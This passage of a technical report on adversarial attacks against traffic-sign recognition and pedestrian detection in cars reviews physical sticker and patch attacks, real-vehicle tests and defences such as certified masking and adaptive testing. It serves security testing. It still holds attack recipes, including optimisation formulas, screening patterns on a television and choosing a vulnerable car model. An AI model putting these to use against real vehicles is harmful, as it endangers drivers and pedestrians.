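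The maximum is outside the average here because one $\delta$ has to serve for all views. It was inside the average in the formula for an attacker who edits pictures, because that attacker could find the worst change for each picture. If both attackers may make equally large changes, a single printed pattern can therefore do no more damage on average than digital changes chosen separately for each view, and it usually does less.

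No computer can average over every possible view, so the attacker uses a random sample of $B$ views, works out how to improve the pattern for that sample, adjusts it, and repeats the process thousands of times. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, used this version:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(t_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big)+\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_p,\,s\big).$$

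The function $F$ compares the model's score for the label the attacker wants with its highest score for any other label. It falls as the first score rises relative to the second, down to a limit the attacker sets. The second term measures the size of the change, which the attacker wants to keep small so that people do not notice it, and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. The constant $s$ is a minimum size below which the attacker gains nothing by shrinking the change, because a very faint pattern can disappear in printing and filming.

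Sitawarin and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging on 1,000 pictures of traffic signs. Without averaging, the attack fooled their classifier with 96.38% of the pictures, but 89.75% of these stopped working after random changes of angle, brightness and size, which left about 10% of the original set. With averaging, 99.07% worked at first and 3.6% of these failed after the same changes, which left 95.5%.

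The result depends on how well $T$ matches conditions on the road. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drew 32 new random views at every step instead of reusing a fixed set, so 3,000 steps covered 96,000 views. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) added blur to imitate a shaking camera and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. They also placed the sign in front of different street scenes, because a car's software has to detect a sign before it can classify it.

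### The limits of printing and sticker area

The classifier that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked reduced every sign image to 32 by 32 pixels. On a poster 30 inches (76 cm) wide, each of those pixels covers about 2.4 cm, so an ordinary printer can reproduce the detail. Colours are harder to reproduce, because a printer cannot match every colour on a screen and sunlight changes the printed ones further. Morgulis and colleagues used only shades of grey, mainly because a coloured speck stands out on a black-and-white speed-limit sign, while grey marks can pass for wear or sun damage. The patterns still had to be fairly strong to survive resizing and printing.

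The mask limits which parts of the sign the attacker can change. If it covers the whole sign, the attacker prints a poster and pastes it over the original. Stickers are enough when the mask covers only a few small rectangles, but this leaves less area to alter, and from far away each sticker may fill only a few pixels of the camera's image.

The attack in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the pattern to the edge of the sign. Its success fell with distance, but the researchers tested it on A4 paper. A print at most 21 cm wide fills about as much of the image at 5 metres as a 76 cm sign does at 18 metres. The results may therefore understate the range of a full-size version, which would still need to be tested.

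### From stop-sign stickers to a car on a track

The method behind the stop-sign stickers, RP2 (robust physical perturbations), needed many photographs of the target sign from different angles and in different light, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues could start from just one. Morgulis and colleagues describe these early stop-sign attacks as white-box.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested signs in conditions a little closer to real traffic, driving towards printed signs on a pole from about 24 metres at roughly 16 km/h, with a camera behind the windscreen. Their software gave the altered traffic sign the label they wanted in 95.74% of the frames where it detected the sign. They also computed a logo meant to be read as a traffic sign, which worked in 56.60% of such frames. But they used their own software to read the signs, and did not test any system built into the car.

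Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, attacked the recognition system of a real car in 2019. They had no access to its internals and expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to work on it. Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television. They filmed the screen from various angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres and ran the footage through a second classifier, which they had not used to compute the patterns. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the usable viewpoints. The researchers printed some of these and set them up around a test track in the Negev desert, along with unaltered signs.

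The car then drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while the researchers read the system's output from its internal network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. But this figure applies only to signs that had already passed the television test. The test matters at least as much as the percentage for a threat model, because an attacker can also test patterns at home and take only the promising ones to the road.

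Results also depend on how success is defined. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the wrong limit they had chosen. They counted no reaction as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence, but an attacker trying to hide a speed limit would count it as a success. Some signs unexpectedly froze the recognition system for about a minute. The researchers counted these as successes too, and the freezes would be classed as denial of service under STRIDE.

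Jia and colleagues tested a 2021-model car three years later. They reported hiding one sign from its recognition system and making the system misread another, but they tried each attack on the car only once.

### Four car models on a car-park roof

In 2025, a team led by Ningfei Wang published a test of traffic sign recognition in four car models. UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the work as a doctoral student, called it the first large-scale evaluation of such systems in top-selling brands. The team did not name the models, but estimated that its tests covered at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

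The researchers tested on the roof of a car park, where they could keep other people and vehicles away. They worked only on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar. A full set contained 14 signs: an unaltered stop sign, an unaltered 25 mph limit, and six altered versions of each. The six versions came from three published methods: RP2, the method of Jia and colleagues, and a 2019 method called SIB. The team ran each method on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped the resulting patterns would also work on the cars. All the patterns were meant to make a car overlook the sign.

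The team reports 30 of the 48 combinations of four cars and 12 altered signs, presumably because some of the cars read only one of the two kinds of sign. They drove past each sign three times, which took more than two hours per model.

The altered sign had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful patterns hid a stop sign, apparently from the same model, which the team calls C2.

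The average is useful for judging the three methods, but it does not describe any of the cars. Two patterns worked on every drive in the C2, while none worked on the other models. An attacker who rents a C2 can try all six stop-sign patterns on a quiet road and then use the best one.

With only three drives, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence), and one that succeeds every time could have a rate as low as 37%. The consistency of the results is more convincing, because none of the 30 combinations gave mixed results. A pattern that works half the time has a one-in-four chance of giving three identical results, and five such patterns would all do so only about once in a thousand tests. Most of the patterns must therefore have worked almost always or almost never. If we treat the 30 combinations as a random sample, which they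 were not, the true average success rate could be up to 22%, still less than half of what the original papers had reported.

Maps cannot explain the failures, because the signs stood on the roof only for the tests and no map included them. The team also looked for evidence that manufacturers combine the camera with other sources of information about signs. For 12 of the 13 brands that offered sign recognition, the websites and manuals mentioned only the camera. Few brands therefore seem to use stored maps, which could protect against stolen or altered stop signs.

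Poor transfer is a more likely explanation. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later compared several attacks on research detectors. A SIB pattern for faking a stop sign fooled the detector it was computed on in 98.6% of simulated pictures, but its success rate against seven other detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. C2, however, was easier to fool than many research models, and the Irvine team could only guess why. The manufacturer might have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make it quicker to dismiss a doubtful sign, or the car might have contained an older model.

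### What the car remembers

The Irvine team also found that cars on sale commonly have a feature it calls spatial memorisation. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed the sign's position or no longer needs the information. This is sensible because a lorry may block the camera's view, but it changes what an attacker has to achieve.

In a simplified model, the car has $n$ independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. Let $p$ be the probability that a hiding pattern works at any one of these chances, and $q$ the probability that the car recognises a false sign at any one of them. To hide the sign, the attacker has to succeed every time. To show the car a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once:

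$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-(1-q)^{n}.$$

If a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, a pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, of hiding it for the whole approach. A false sign that the car recognises 10% of the time has a probability of $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65%, of appearing on the dashboard. The hiding pattern succeeds nine times as often when a tester counts individual frames, but the false sign succeeds nearly twice as often when the tester counts approaches.

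The first kind of count measures model-level success, or how often the model gets a picture wrong, and the second measures system-level success, or how often the car ends up with the wrong sign. The Irvine team devised two system-level measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for false signs, which it calls appearing attacks. It calculated that the difference between SysHA and SysAA can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the simplified model gives 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for a false sign, a difference of almost exactly that size. A frame count would put both at 50%, about 47 points too high for hiding and 47 points too low for a false sign.

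The team then re-examined the older attacks with the new system-level measures. In white-box tests on research models, the hiding attack had looked about three times as effective as the false sign by frame count. With the new measures the order reversed, and the false sign could be two to five times as effective across the white-box and transfer tests.

Some apparent improvements also lost most of their value. SIB nests a small pattern inside a larger one, so that the inner part works at short range and the outer part at long range. When the team added this refinement to an RP2 pattern for a false stop sign, the results were:

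| Distance | RP2 alone | RP2 with the nested pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 86.8% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 64.7% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 66.9% | 88.3% |
| 20–25 m | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| Average | 67.6% | 82.8% |
| SysAA | 98.2% | 100% |

The refinement adds 15 percentage points to the average but less than two to the system-level result, because a car that stores the sign in memory needs to recognise it only once. The simplified model would give 100% for these distance bands even without the refinement, since RP2 alone always worked between five and ten metres, so SysAA is evidently a little stricter than that model.

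The independence assumption is the weakest part of the simplified model. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same picture, so a pattern that fails in one will probably fail in the next. If all ten chances always had the same outcome, the hiding pattern would succeed in 90% of approaches and the false sign in 10%, the same rates as for a car with no memory. Real cars must fall somewhere between this case and full independence. On the car-park roof, the car had several chances to recognise the sign on each drive, yet repeated drives always gave the same result, which would be unlikely if the chances were independent. Views from very different distances are closer to being independent, so a tester should base $n$ on a handful of distances rather than several hundred frames.

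### False signs on two cars

The Irvine team had tested only sign-hiding patterns on the four cars, and its conclusions about false signs came from calculations and tests on research models. UC Irvine blurred this distinction in its announcement. It reported that stickers on stop signs or speed-limit signs could confuse self-driving vehicles and that attacks could make nonexistent signs appear, although no speed-limit attack had worked on the cars. It also quoted Wang, who said the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

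In November 2025, Ma and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence. Two of them, including Wang, were members of the Irvine team, so their work continues the earlier study more than it independently checks it. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture. The attacker adjusts the picture until a detector classifies it as a particular sign, while leaving out features people would recognise that sign by. The result might look like street art with a panda in it.

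The method exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When Ma and colleagues generated stop signs without the word "STOP", only 19% of people recognised them, but the detector, which relied more on shape and colour, recognised them in 82% of the pictures.

The team drove two production cars past the patterns on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario, with the pattern either ahead of the car or to one side. A back-seat passenger checked whether the sign appeared on the dashboard or the central display. After each run, the driver moved the car away until the system had cleared the sign from its memory, so that an earlier detection could not count as a new success. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

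This is much stronger evidence than a calculation, but it covers only two models and two kinds of sign, in good light. It also shows only what appeared on the display, and neither kind was the stop sign that had worried Wang.

The team tested false stop signs with its own camera and a research detector, which recognised the sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that the car's memory would raise the night-time figure to 100% at system level. The simplified model gives a similar result, since ten chances at 47.8% each make at least one detection more than 99.8% likely. But nobody drove one of the production cars past a false stop sign at night, and poor visibility could make the detector miss the sign throughout an approach.

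A car may also detect a false sign, and even show it on the dashboard, too late to brake for it. In a driving simulator, the DiffSign pattern caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while the older patterns caused none. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range. The detector recognised their pattern from as far away as 30 metres, but the SIB pattern only from about 15, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.1 seconds.

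### Would a stricter memory help?

A designer might first consider making the system recognise a sign several times before remembering it. The table shows how this requirement affects the same two attacks in the simplified model, with ten chances to recognise the sign.

| Detections needed before the car remembers the sign | False sign succeeds | Hiding pattern succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
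| 2 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 7% | 93% |

The stricter rule works well against the weak false sign but badly against the hiding pattern. It has almost no effect on how well the car reads unaltered signs. If the car has an 80% probability of recognising an unaltered sign at each chance, even the strictest of the three rules would make it miss fewer than one in 10,000. Testing only on unaltered signs would therefore not reveal the rule's drawback.

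The two columns add up to 100% because the car recognises a real stop sign under a good hiding pattern as often as it recognises a weak false sign, about once in ten chances. No rule that only counts detections can distinguish the two, so strengthening protection against one attack weakens it against the other. A stricter rule also does little against a strong false sign. If the car recognises the sign at half its chances, it will still reach three detections in 95% of approaches.

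Designers could also make the car discard a stored sign if it has a clear view of the location at ten metres and no longer detects a sign there. This would remove false signs that work only from a distance. But an attacker could then make the car discard a genuine stop sign by using a pattern that hides it only at close range, which doesn't work against the present design.

The car needs information from another source, such as a stored map, to tell a half-hidden real sign from a half-convincing fake. Another defence is to filter the picture for suspicious patterns, but attackers can adapt to that too. DiffSign appears to be the only later work to account for the memory in tests on real cars, and nobody seems to have published a test of a changed memory rule.

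### Separate entries in the threat model

If an analyst lists "adversarial sticker on a sign" as a single entry in the threat model, attacks that the memory affects in opposite ways will get the same rating. The evidence supports at least four separate entries.

| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | Effect of the memory | Evidence from real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign | The sign itself | Protects the car | 2 of 30 combinations on four models |
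| Show a false sign | Any surface in view of the camera | Helps the attacker | 97% of runs on two models |
| Turn one sign into another | The sign itself | Depends on which reading the car keeps | About 40% of preselected signs on one car |
| Freeze the recognition system | A sign the car will pass | Unknown | Seen on one car in 2019 |

Hiding a real sign and showing a false one differ in the access they require as well as in difficulty. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to touch public property at a particular junction, where an inspector may notice the change. A false sign can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, and a van can keep it in front of the victim for several kilometres.

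The outcome of the third attack depends largely on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Suppose an altered 30 sign reads as 80 from a distance and correctly from close up. A car that keeps its first reading will show 80, while one that uses the latest reading will change to 30. If the pattern works only from close up, only the car that uses the latest reading will end up showing 80. The Irvine team raised this possibility but did not test it, and the manufacturer can answer the question by checking the design.

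The damage also depends on whether the car acts on signs by itself or only informs the driver. A car that acts on them may drive into crossing traffic if it misses a stop sign, or be hit from behind if it obeys a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway. Both errors are much less serious if the system only informs the driver, because most drivers would notice that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway makes no sense. An analyst should therefore rate the same sticker again whenever an update allows the car to act on signs by itself.

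The ranking of false signs also depends on simpler alternatives. Anyone can buy or make an ordinary speed-limit sign and put it up by the road, where it will fool the driver as well as the car. By Breier and Hou's test, this is a better attack than a computed pattern unless the attacker needs people not to notice. DiffSign is only moderately good at avoiding notice. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought its pictures contained a real sign, and only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. A computed false sign is still a concern where an ordinary fake sign would soon be reported, or where the attacker wants an explanation ready if the police ask about the van.

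The sticker's feasibility rating in the earlier scoring example depended on whether patterns computed on public models transfer to the car. The Irvine results show that this can differ from one car model to the next, so a manufacturer can't rely on a published average and has to drive its own cars past the signs.

### Testing the whole car

The most important result is the share of approaches in which the car displays or obeys the wrong sign. Testers should also clear the car's memory before each run and record the distance at which the sign first appeared, since a late error may be harmless. They need to drive past unaltered signs too, because if the car already misses one sign in five in evening light, a useless hiding pattern will look fairly effective.

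Testing a sign enough times takes hours. Showing that a pattern succeeds less than about 5% of the time would require 60 straight failures. At the Irvine team's pace of roughly three minutes per drive, that would take three hours, during which the light would change. The team estimated that 30 attempts with each of its signs would take at least ten hours. Placing copies of the sign around a circular track, as in the Negev test, would give testers several approaches per lap.

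Outside researchers see only the final output, but a manufacturer can also record what the model detected in every frame. Those records would have helped explain the 28 attacks that had no effect. In one car, the pattern may never have fooled the model. In another, it may have fooled the model in nine frames out of ten, and the driver saw the right sign only because the car made one lucky detection and remembered it. Both cars pass the test, but the second would be at risk of failing after an update that shortened the memory or required more detections. A manufacturer should therefore keep the model-level figures to measure the remaining margin, and repeat the whole-car test after every change to the model or the software that uses its detections.

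The Irvine team informed the makers of all four models, including those whose cars resisted every pattern. Its paper mentions no reply, fix or re-test. The team kept the models anonymous to protect the companies, so C2 owners can't find out that their car is affected or whether an update has helped. Ma and colleagues concealed the brands of their two cars for similar reasons.

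## Defences against adversarial patches, and attacks adapted to them

If a red team reports that a printed patch hides pedestrians from a car's object detector, the carmaker can train the detector on patched images or remove the patch from each image before detection. It can also add a second kind of sensor or use a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the detector's answer. Any defence it chooses has to withstand an attacker who knows about it.

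### Training on patched images

In patch training, the developer computes a patch that misleads the current model, puts it into training pictures with the correct labels, and adjusts the model until it answers correctly. The developer then computes a new patch against the improved model and repeats the process:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+M\cdot\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

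Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and the mask $M$ confines the change $\delta$ to the patch, as it did for stickers on signs. The maximum is over the attacker's choice of $\delta$, and the minimum is over the developer's choice of $\theta$.

Training a model on adversarial patches takes a lot of computation because the search for a patch runs inside every training step, and a street scene may contain many objects that could carry one. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation to roughly that of ordinary training. The method places a patch at random within the outline of each object, since a patch in a fixed position would reveal where the object is. It divides the patch into squares and keeps the half that most affect the model's error. It also adds a very faint change to the whole picture, because training on small patches alone gave poor protection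 against clothing covered in a computed pattern.

Against two such clothing patterns, the trained detector reached an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4%. Average precision combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For one of the patterns, the score was 29.7 percentage points higher than with earlier defences, but a car that relied on this detector would still miss many pedestrians. When Li and colleagues doubled the size of the training patches, the model became less robust, possibly because the patches covered too much of the object for the model to learn from it. *IPG* (2025) notes that a model may resist only the kinds of patches used to train it.

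### Finding and removing the patch

A removal program looks for the patch and blacks it out, smooths it or fills it in. Some programs look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because many computed patches resemble coloured noise. Others use a model trained on pictures of patches, or a generative model trained on ordinary pictures. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a program that uses an image generator to replace the patch with harmless content.

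*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine patch-removal programs on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the patches reduced the average precision for detecting people to 30.7%. Two of the programs, NutNet and PAD, raised it to 76.5% and 76.1%, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. In the worst combination of patch and detector, NutNet's result fell to 55.8% and PAD's to 41.0%.

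NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but another program restored detection best, so counting the pedestrians detected is a better test of a defence than counting the patches found. Zheng and colleagues also tested the defences on photographs of 30 printed patches. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost head-on, and a pedestrian hiding from an approaching car would naturally turn the patch towards it.

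Trying to remove patches can make an attack more successful. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports an attack's success rate on five data sets before and after PAD processed the images. The rate rose from 38.4% to 50.7% on KITTI, a set of street scenes, and from 43.1% to 48.4% on another driving set. It fell on the other three by at most about six percentage points. PAD often missed patches in high-resolution images and sometimes mistook the buildings behind a pedestrian for a patch. The researchers had computed these patches on an older detector, YOLOv2, so an attacker who also targeted PAD could presumably do better.

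### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University found a way to avoid searching for the patch. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover different parts of a picture and compare the labels that a classifier gives. The method works with any image classifier and normally uses 36 masks, arranged in a grid of six by six:

1. The program blanks out one square of the picture, runs the classifier, and repeats this with each of the other masks. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
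2. If they disagree, it notes the most common label and turns to each mask that produced a different one. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one.
3. If every two-mask picture gets the same label as the picture with the first mask alone, the program returns that label. Otherwise it discards the label and tries the next dissenting mask.
4. If no dissenting label survives, it returns the most common one.

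Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". The classifier outputs "speed limit" with 34 of the masks, "yield" with one, and "stop" with the one that covers the patch. The program discards "yield" because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the output to "stop". It keeps "stop" because the patch is already hidden, so adding a second mask doesn't change the output.

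For this to work, at least one mask must cover the whole patch wherever it is. If the picture is $n$ pixels wide, the patch $p$ pixels wide, and there are $k$ masks in each row, the distance $s$ between neighbouring masks and the mask width $m$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide, and for these sizes $s$ is 33 and $m$ is 64. Each mask is therefore twice as wide as the patch and hides about 8% of the picture.

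If the classifier labels the unpatched picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the stated size can make the program return a wrong label. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. The first round cannot produce unanimous agreement on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and the classifier then labels the picture correctly. A wrong dissenting label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks also hides the patch. If a wrong label is the most common in the first round, the correct label is among the dissenters and passes the second round.

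The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker computed the patch or how much the attacker knows. Within its limits, it removes the need to test attacks one by one.

On ImageNet, a test set with 1,000 kinds of object, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of classifier without it. For 62.1% of pictures, it certified that a patch covering 2% of the picture could not change the correct label. It labelled another 21.8% correctly when there was no patch but could not certify them, so a patch might change those labels.

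The defence took 672.4 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres. Using fewer masks cut the time to 78.8 milliseconds, in which the car travels about one metre, but the certified share fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks on several processors in parallel or checking only some of the frames in a video.

The designer also has to guess the largest patch an attacker will use, since the proof does not cover a bigger one. Two patches are harder to defend against than one of the same total area. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, the share of pictures certified as robust was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

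### Certificates for traffic signs

A defence's results on ImageNet are a poor guide to how it will perform on road signs, because people can usually recognise a partly covered dog, but a 30 sign with its digits covered looks just like an 80 sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of their test pictures with normally trained classifiers. With the smaller classifier, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. With the larger classifier, accuracy on signs with computed patches was slightly lower with PatchCleanser (74.6%) than with no defence (76.6%).

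Training the classifiers on signs with two masks over them, often with one near the centre, raised the larger classifier's certified share from 4.8% to 60.0%, and its accuracy on patched signs reached 85.7%. However, it misread 6.3% of unaltered signs, compared with 0.8% for the normally trained classifier without the defence. A car with this defence could therefore make many ordinary errors for each attack it prevents, unless repeated readings of the same sign correct them.

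The certificate covers one square patch that takes up 2.4% of the picture's area. On a 76 cm wide sign that fills the picture, that is a sticker about 12 cm across. The certificate doesn't cover several stickers or a poster over the whole sign, which researchers have also used. Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 pictures with digital patches, so they have yet to show how well the trained classifiers work against printed ones.

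### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

The table compares defences against a patch of about 2% on ImageNet. The underlying classifiers differ, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Defence | Correct without a patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE (2024), a faster successor | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask (2025) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

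In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim the highest figure, 75.5%, with a single round of masking. Their masks cover each possible patch position six times. If the labels disagree, the program looks for one that occurs exactly six times and returns it. Their four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover the patch. But coverage alone does not stop an attacker from making a wrong label occur six times, because the patch remains visible in all the other masked pictures. Designers should not rely on the 75.5% until somebody checks this independently.

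MRCert has the lowest figure in the table, but it addresses a limitation of the older methods. PatchCleanser's certificate requires the correct label of an unaltered picture, so a carmaker can calculate how many test pictures are safe, but the car can't tell whether the picture it has just taken is safe. Using the classifier's own label instead does not solve this. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that a picture with a successful patch can then never get a certificate, because the mask over the patch always changes the label.

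Their method applies up to four masks and can certify the answer for a picture that already contains a patch. In a test with real attacks and patches covering about 2% of the picture, it certified the correct answer for 24.8% of the pictures on which the attack had fooled the classifier. A car could act on certified answers and treat the rest with caution, but it would have to be cautious most of the time. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

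These methods all label whole pictures, but the red team's patch hid a pedestrian from a detector, which has to locate objects as well as label them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which runs a detector on masked pictures and can certify that it will still find a particular object. Its certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, and it lost about one point of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Li and colleagues still consider certified defences for detectors too slow and able to protect only against very small changes.

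### Objects that fool two sensors

Adding a second kind of sensor avoids the masks and their drawbacks. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera in 80% of approaches, and the car's lidar misses a pedestrian by chance in 2%. If the failures are independent and the car stops when either sensor detects a person, it misses the pedestrian in 1.6% of approaches. This calculation doesn't hold if one object can mislead both sensors.

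In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues built objects that a system combining cameras with lidar would overlook. Gupta and Passerone list their work among attacks on cars that use both sensors. A printed pattern changes the colours in a picture but hardly affects where a laser beam meets the surface, so Cao's team changed the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones. Small bumps and dents alter both the shading in the camera's picture and the points that the lidar measures, so the team could search for one shape that deceived the combined system. They reported success rates above 90% and confirmed the effect with 3D-printed objects. In a simulator, a self-driving system collided with the object every time.

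Later attacks suggest that this was not limited to one pair of sensors. One group optimised the outline of a patch so that it hid pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras in physical tests. Optimising the outline makes sense because a shape can appear in both kinds of picture, while printed colours may disappear in infrared.

In the frustum attack, Hallyburton and colleagues feed the lidar false points that are consistent with what the camera records, so the two sensors appear to agree. Gupta and Passerone report tests on five models that combined the sensors in three different ways. Trusting a detection only when both sensors support it would therefore not be enough.

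An extra sensor still helps against the patch in the red team's report, and it forces the attacker to build an object instead of printing a sheet of paper. A re-test with the old patch would measure only the first benefit. The tester should also try to build an object that fools the exact combination of sensors, including the software that merges their data.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The same applies to a removal program. Let $r$ be the program and $x_\delta$ a picture with the patch $\delta$ in it. An attacker who knows about the program looks for the patch that gives the largest average value of

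$$L\big(f(r(x_\delta)),\,y\big),$$

so a patch counts as good only if it still misleads the detector after the program has run. Many programs remove everything above a fixed threshold, and such an abrupt rule gives the search no indication of how to improve the patch. The attacker can use a smooth approximation of the rule during the search and check the result on the real program. Without this step, the attack may be too weak to test the defence.

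In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Most of these defences were meant to stop faint changes to a whole picture, not patches, but the lesson about testing still applies to patch defences because the developers' attacks were too weak. The team found that such tests cannot be fully automated, since each defence needs an attack designed for it.

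Recent patch defences have had similar trouble. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a program that detects patches and an attack designed to evade it. The same attack was not adapted to two older programs, Jedi and Themis, but it still reduced their detection rates well below what their developers had reported against attackers who knew the defence. DisPatch's developers also report good results against their own adaptive attacks, but the results for Jedi and Themis show why an outside team should repeat such tests.

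Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC, the fastest defence in their comparison, was easy to bypass, whereas PAD, which was very slow, was largely unaffected. They suggest that complex or random processing makes an adapted patch harder to compute. Yet PAD had made some attacks on street scenes more successful, so resistance to adaptation is of little use if the defence works poorly to begin with.

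A report on a re-test should give the attack's success rate without the defence, with the defence and the original patch, and with the defence and an adapted patch. Suppose these rates are 80%, 10% and 60%. Against the original patch, the defence stops seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it stops only one in four when an attacker knows about the defence and adapts the patch. Someone who reads only the first two rates will overestimate the protection.

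DARPA paid for tools to make such tests easier to repeat. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, produced Armory, software that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. DARPA made these resources public and in 2024 was passing the programme's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA's later SABER programme extends the testing to vehicles in the field.

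APRICOT was still a standard point of comparison in 2025, when Zheng and colleagues counted 60 types of patch and 1,011 images in it. Their own collection has 94,000 images. Both are useful for checking that a new defence stops old patches, but no fixed collection can provide an adaptive attack, because its patches were made before the defence. An adaptive attack requires software like Armory and someone who understands how the defence works.

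### How much should the tester know?

Manufacturers can reasonably object that adaptive white-box tests are too severe, because few attackers have a carmaker's model and the source code of its defence. On the car-park roof, patterns computed on research models had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations. A company that insists on surviving the worst case might reject a cheap patch-removal program that would stop most real attempts, or accept a certified defence that misreads ordinary signs far more often.

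But an attacker can do a lot without inside knowledge. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes patches that start small, grow when necessary and are built using only a detector's responses. Patches up to 160 pixels wide succeeded in 65–70% of cases on YOLO and 86–87% on Faster R-CNN. One version needed a median of 529 queries on YOLO, which a fast detector could answer in less than a minute. These were digital tests in which the attacker could see the detector's confidence scores. A car's dashboard does not show these scores, but somebody who buys the camera unit and connects it to a computer may be able to read them.

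*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches lowered the accuracy of the common classifier ResNet-18 from 76.08% to 29.78% and transferred well across ten models. Transfer to the cars on the roof was much rarer.

Another problem with the objection is that an attacker without the car's model may still know, from a supplier's brochure, that the car removes patches. They can obtain a similar patch-removal program, compute a patch that survives it, and hope that the patch transfers to the car. A test that denies the attacker access to the model should therefore still include adaptive attacks.

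A sensible tester would begin with full knowledge, because this is the quickest way to learn whether a working patch exists. If one does, the tester can remove access to the model, then to the defence, and measure how the success rate changes. The results belong in the feasibility rating. The sticker attack had a risk of 5 with public knowledge and 3 if it needed the carmaker's own model. If the adapted patch needs only restricted information about the removal program, it scores 14 points on the car standard's scale, which gives a risk of 4.

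The carmaker may accept the risk of 3 and sell the car. That decision depends on the model staying secret, which the carmaker should record as an assumption. If somebody copies the model from a scrapped car and publishes it, the risk returns to 5, and the carmaker already has a patch for testing the next fix.

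## Keeping a catalogue of attacks current: MITRE ATLAS

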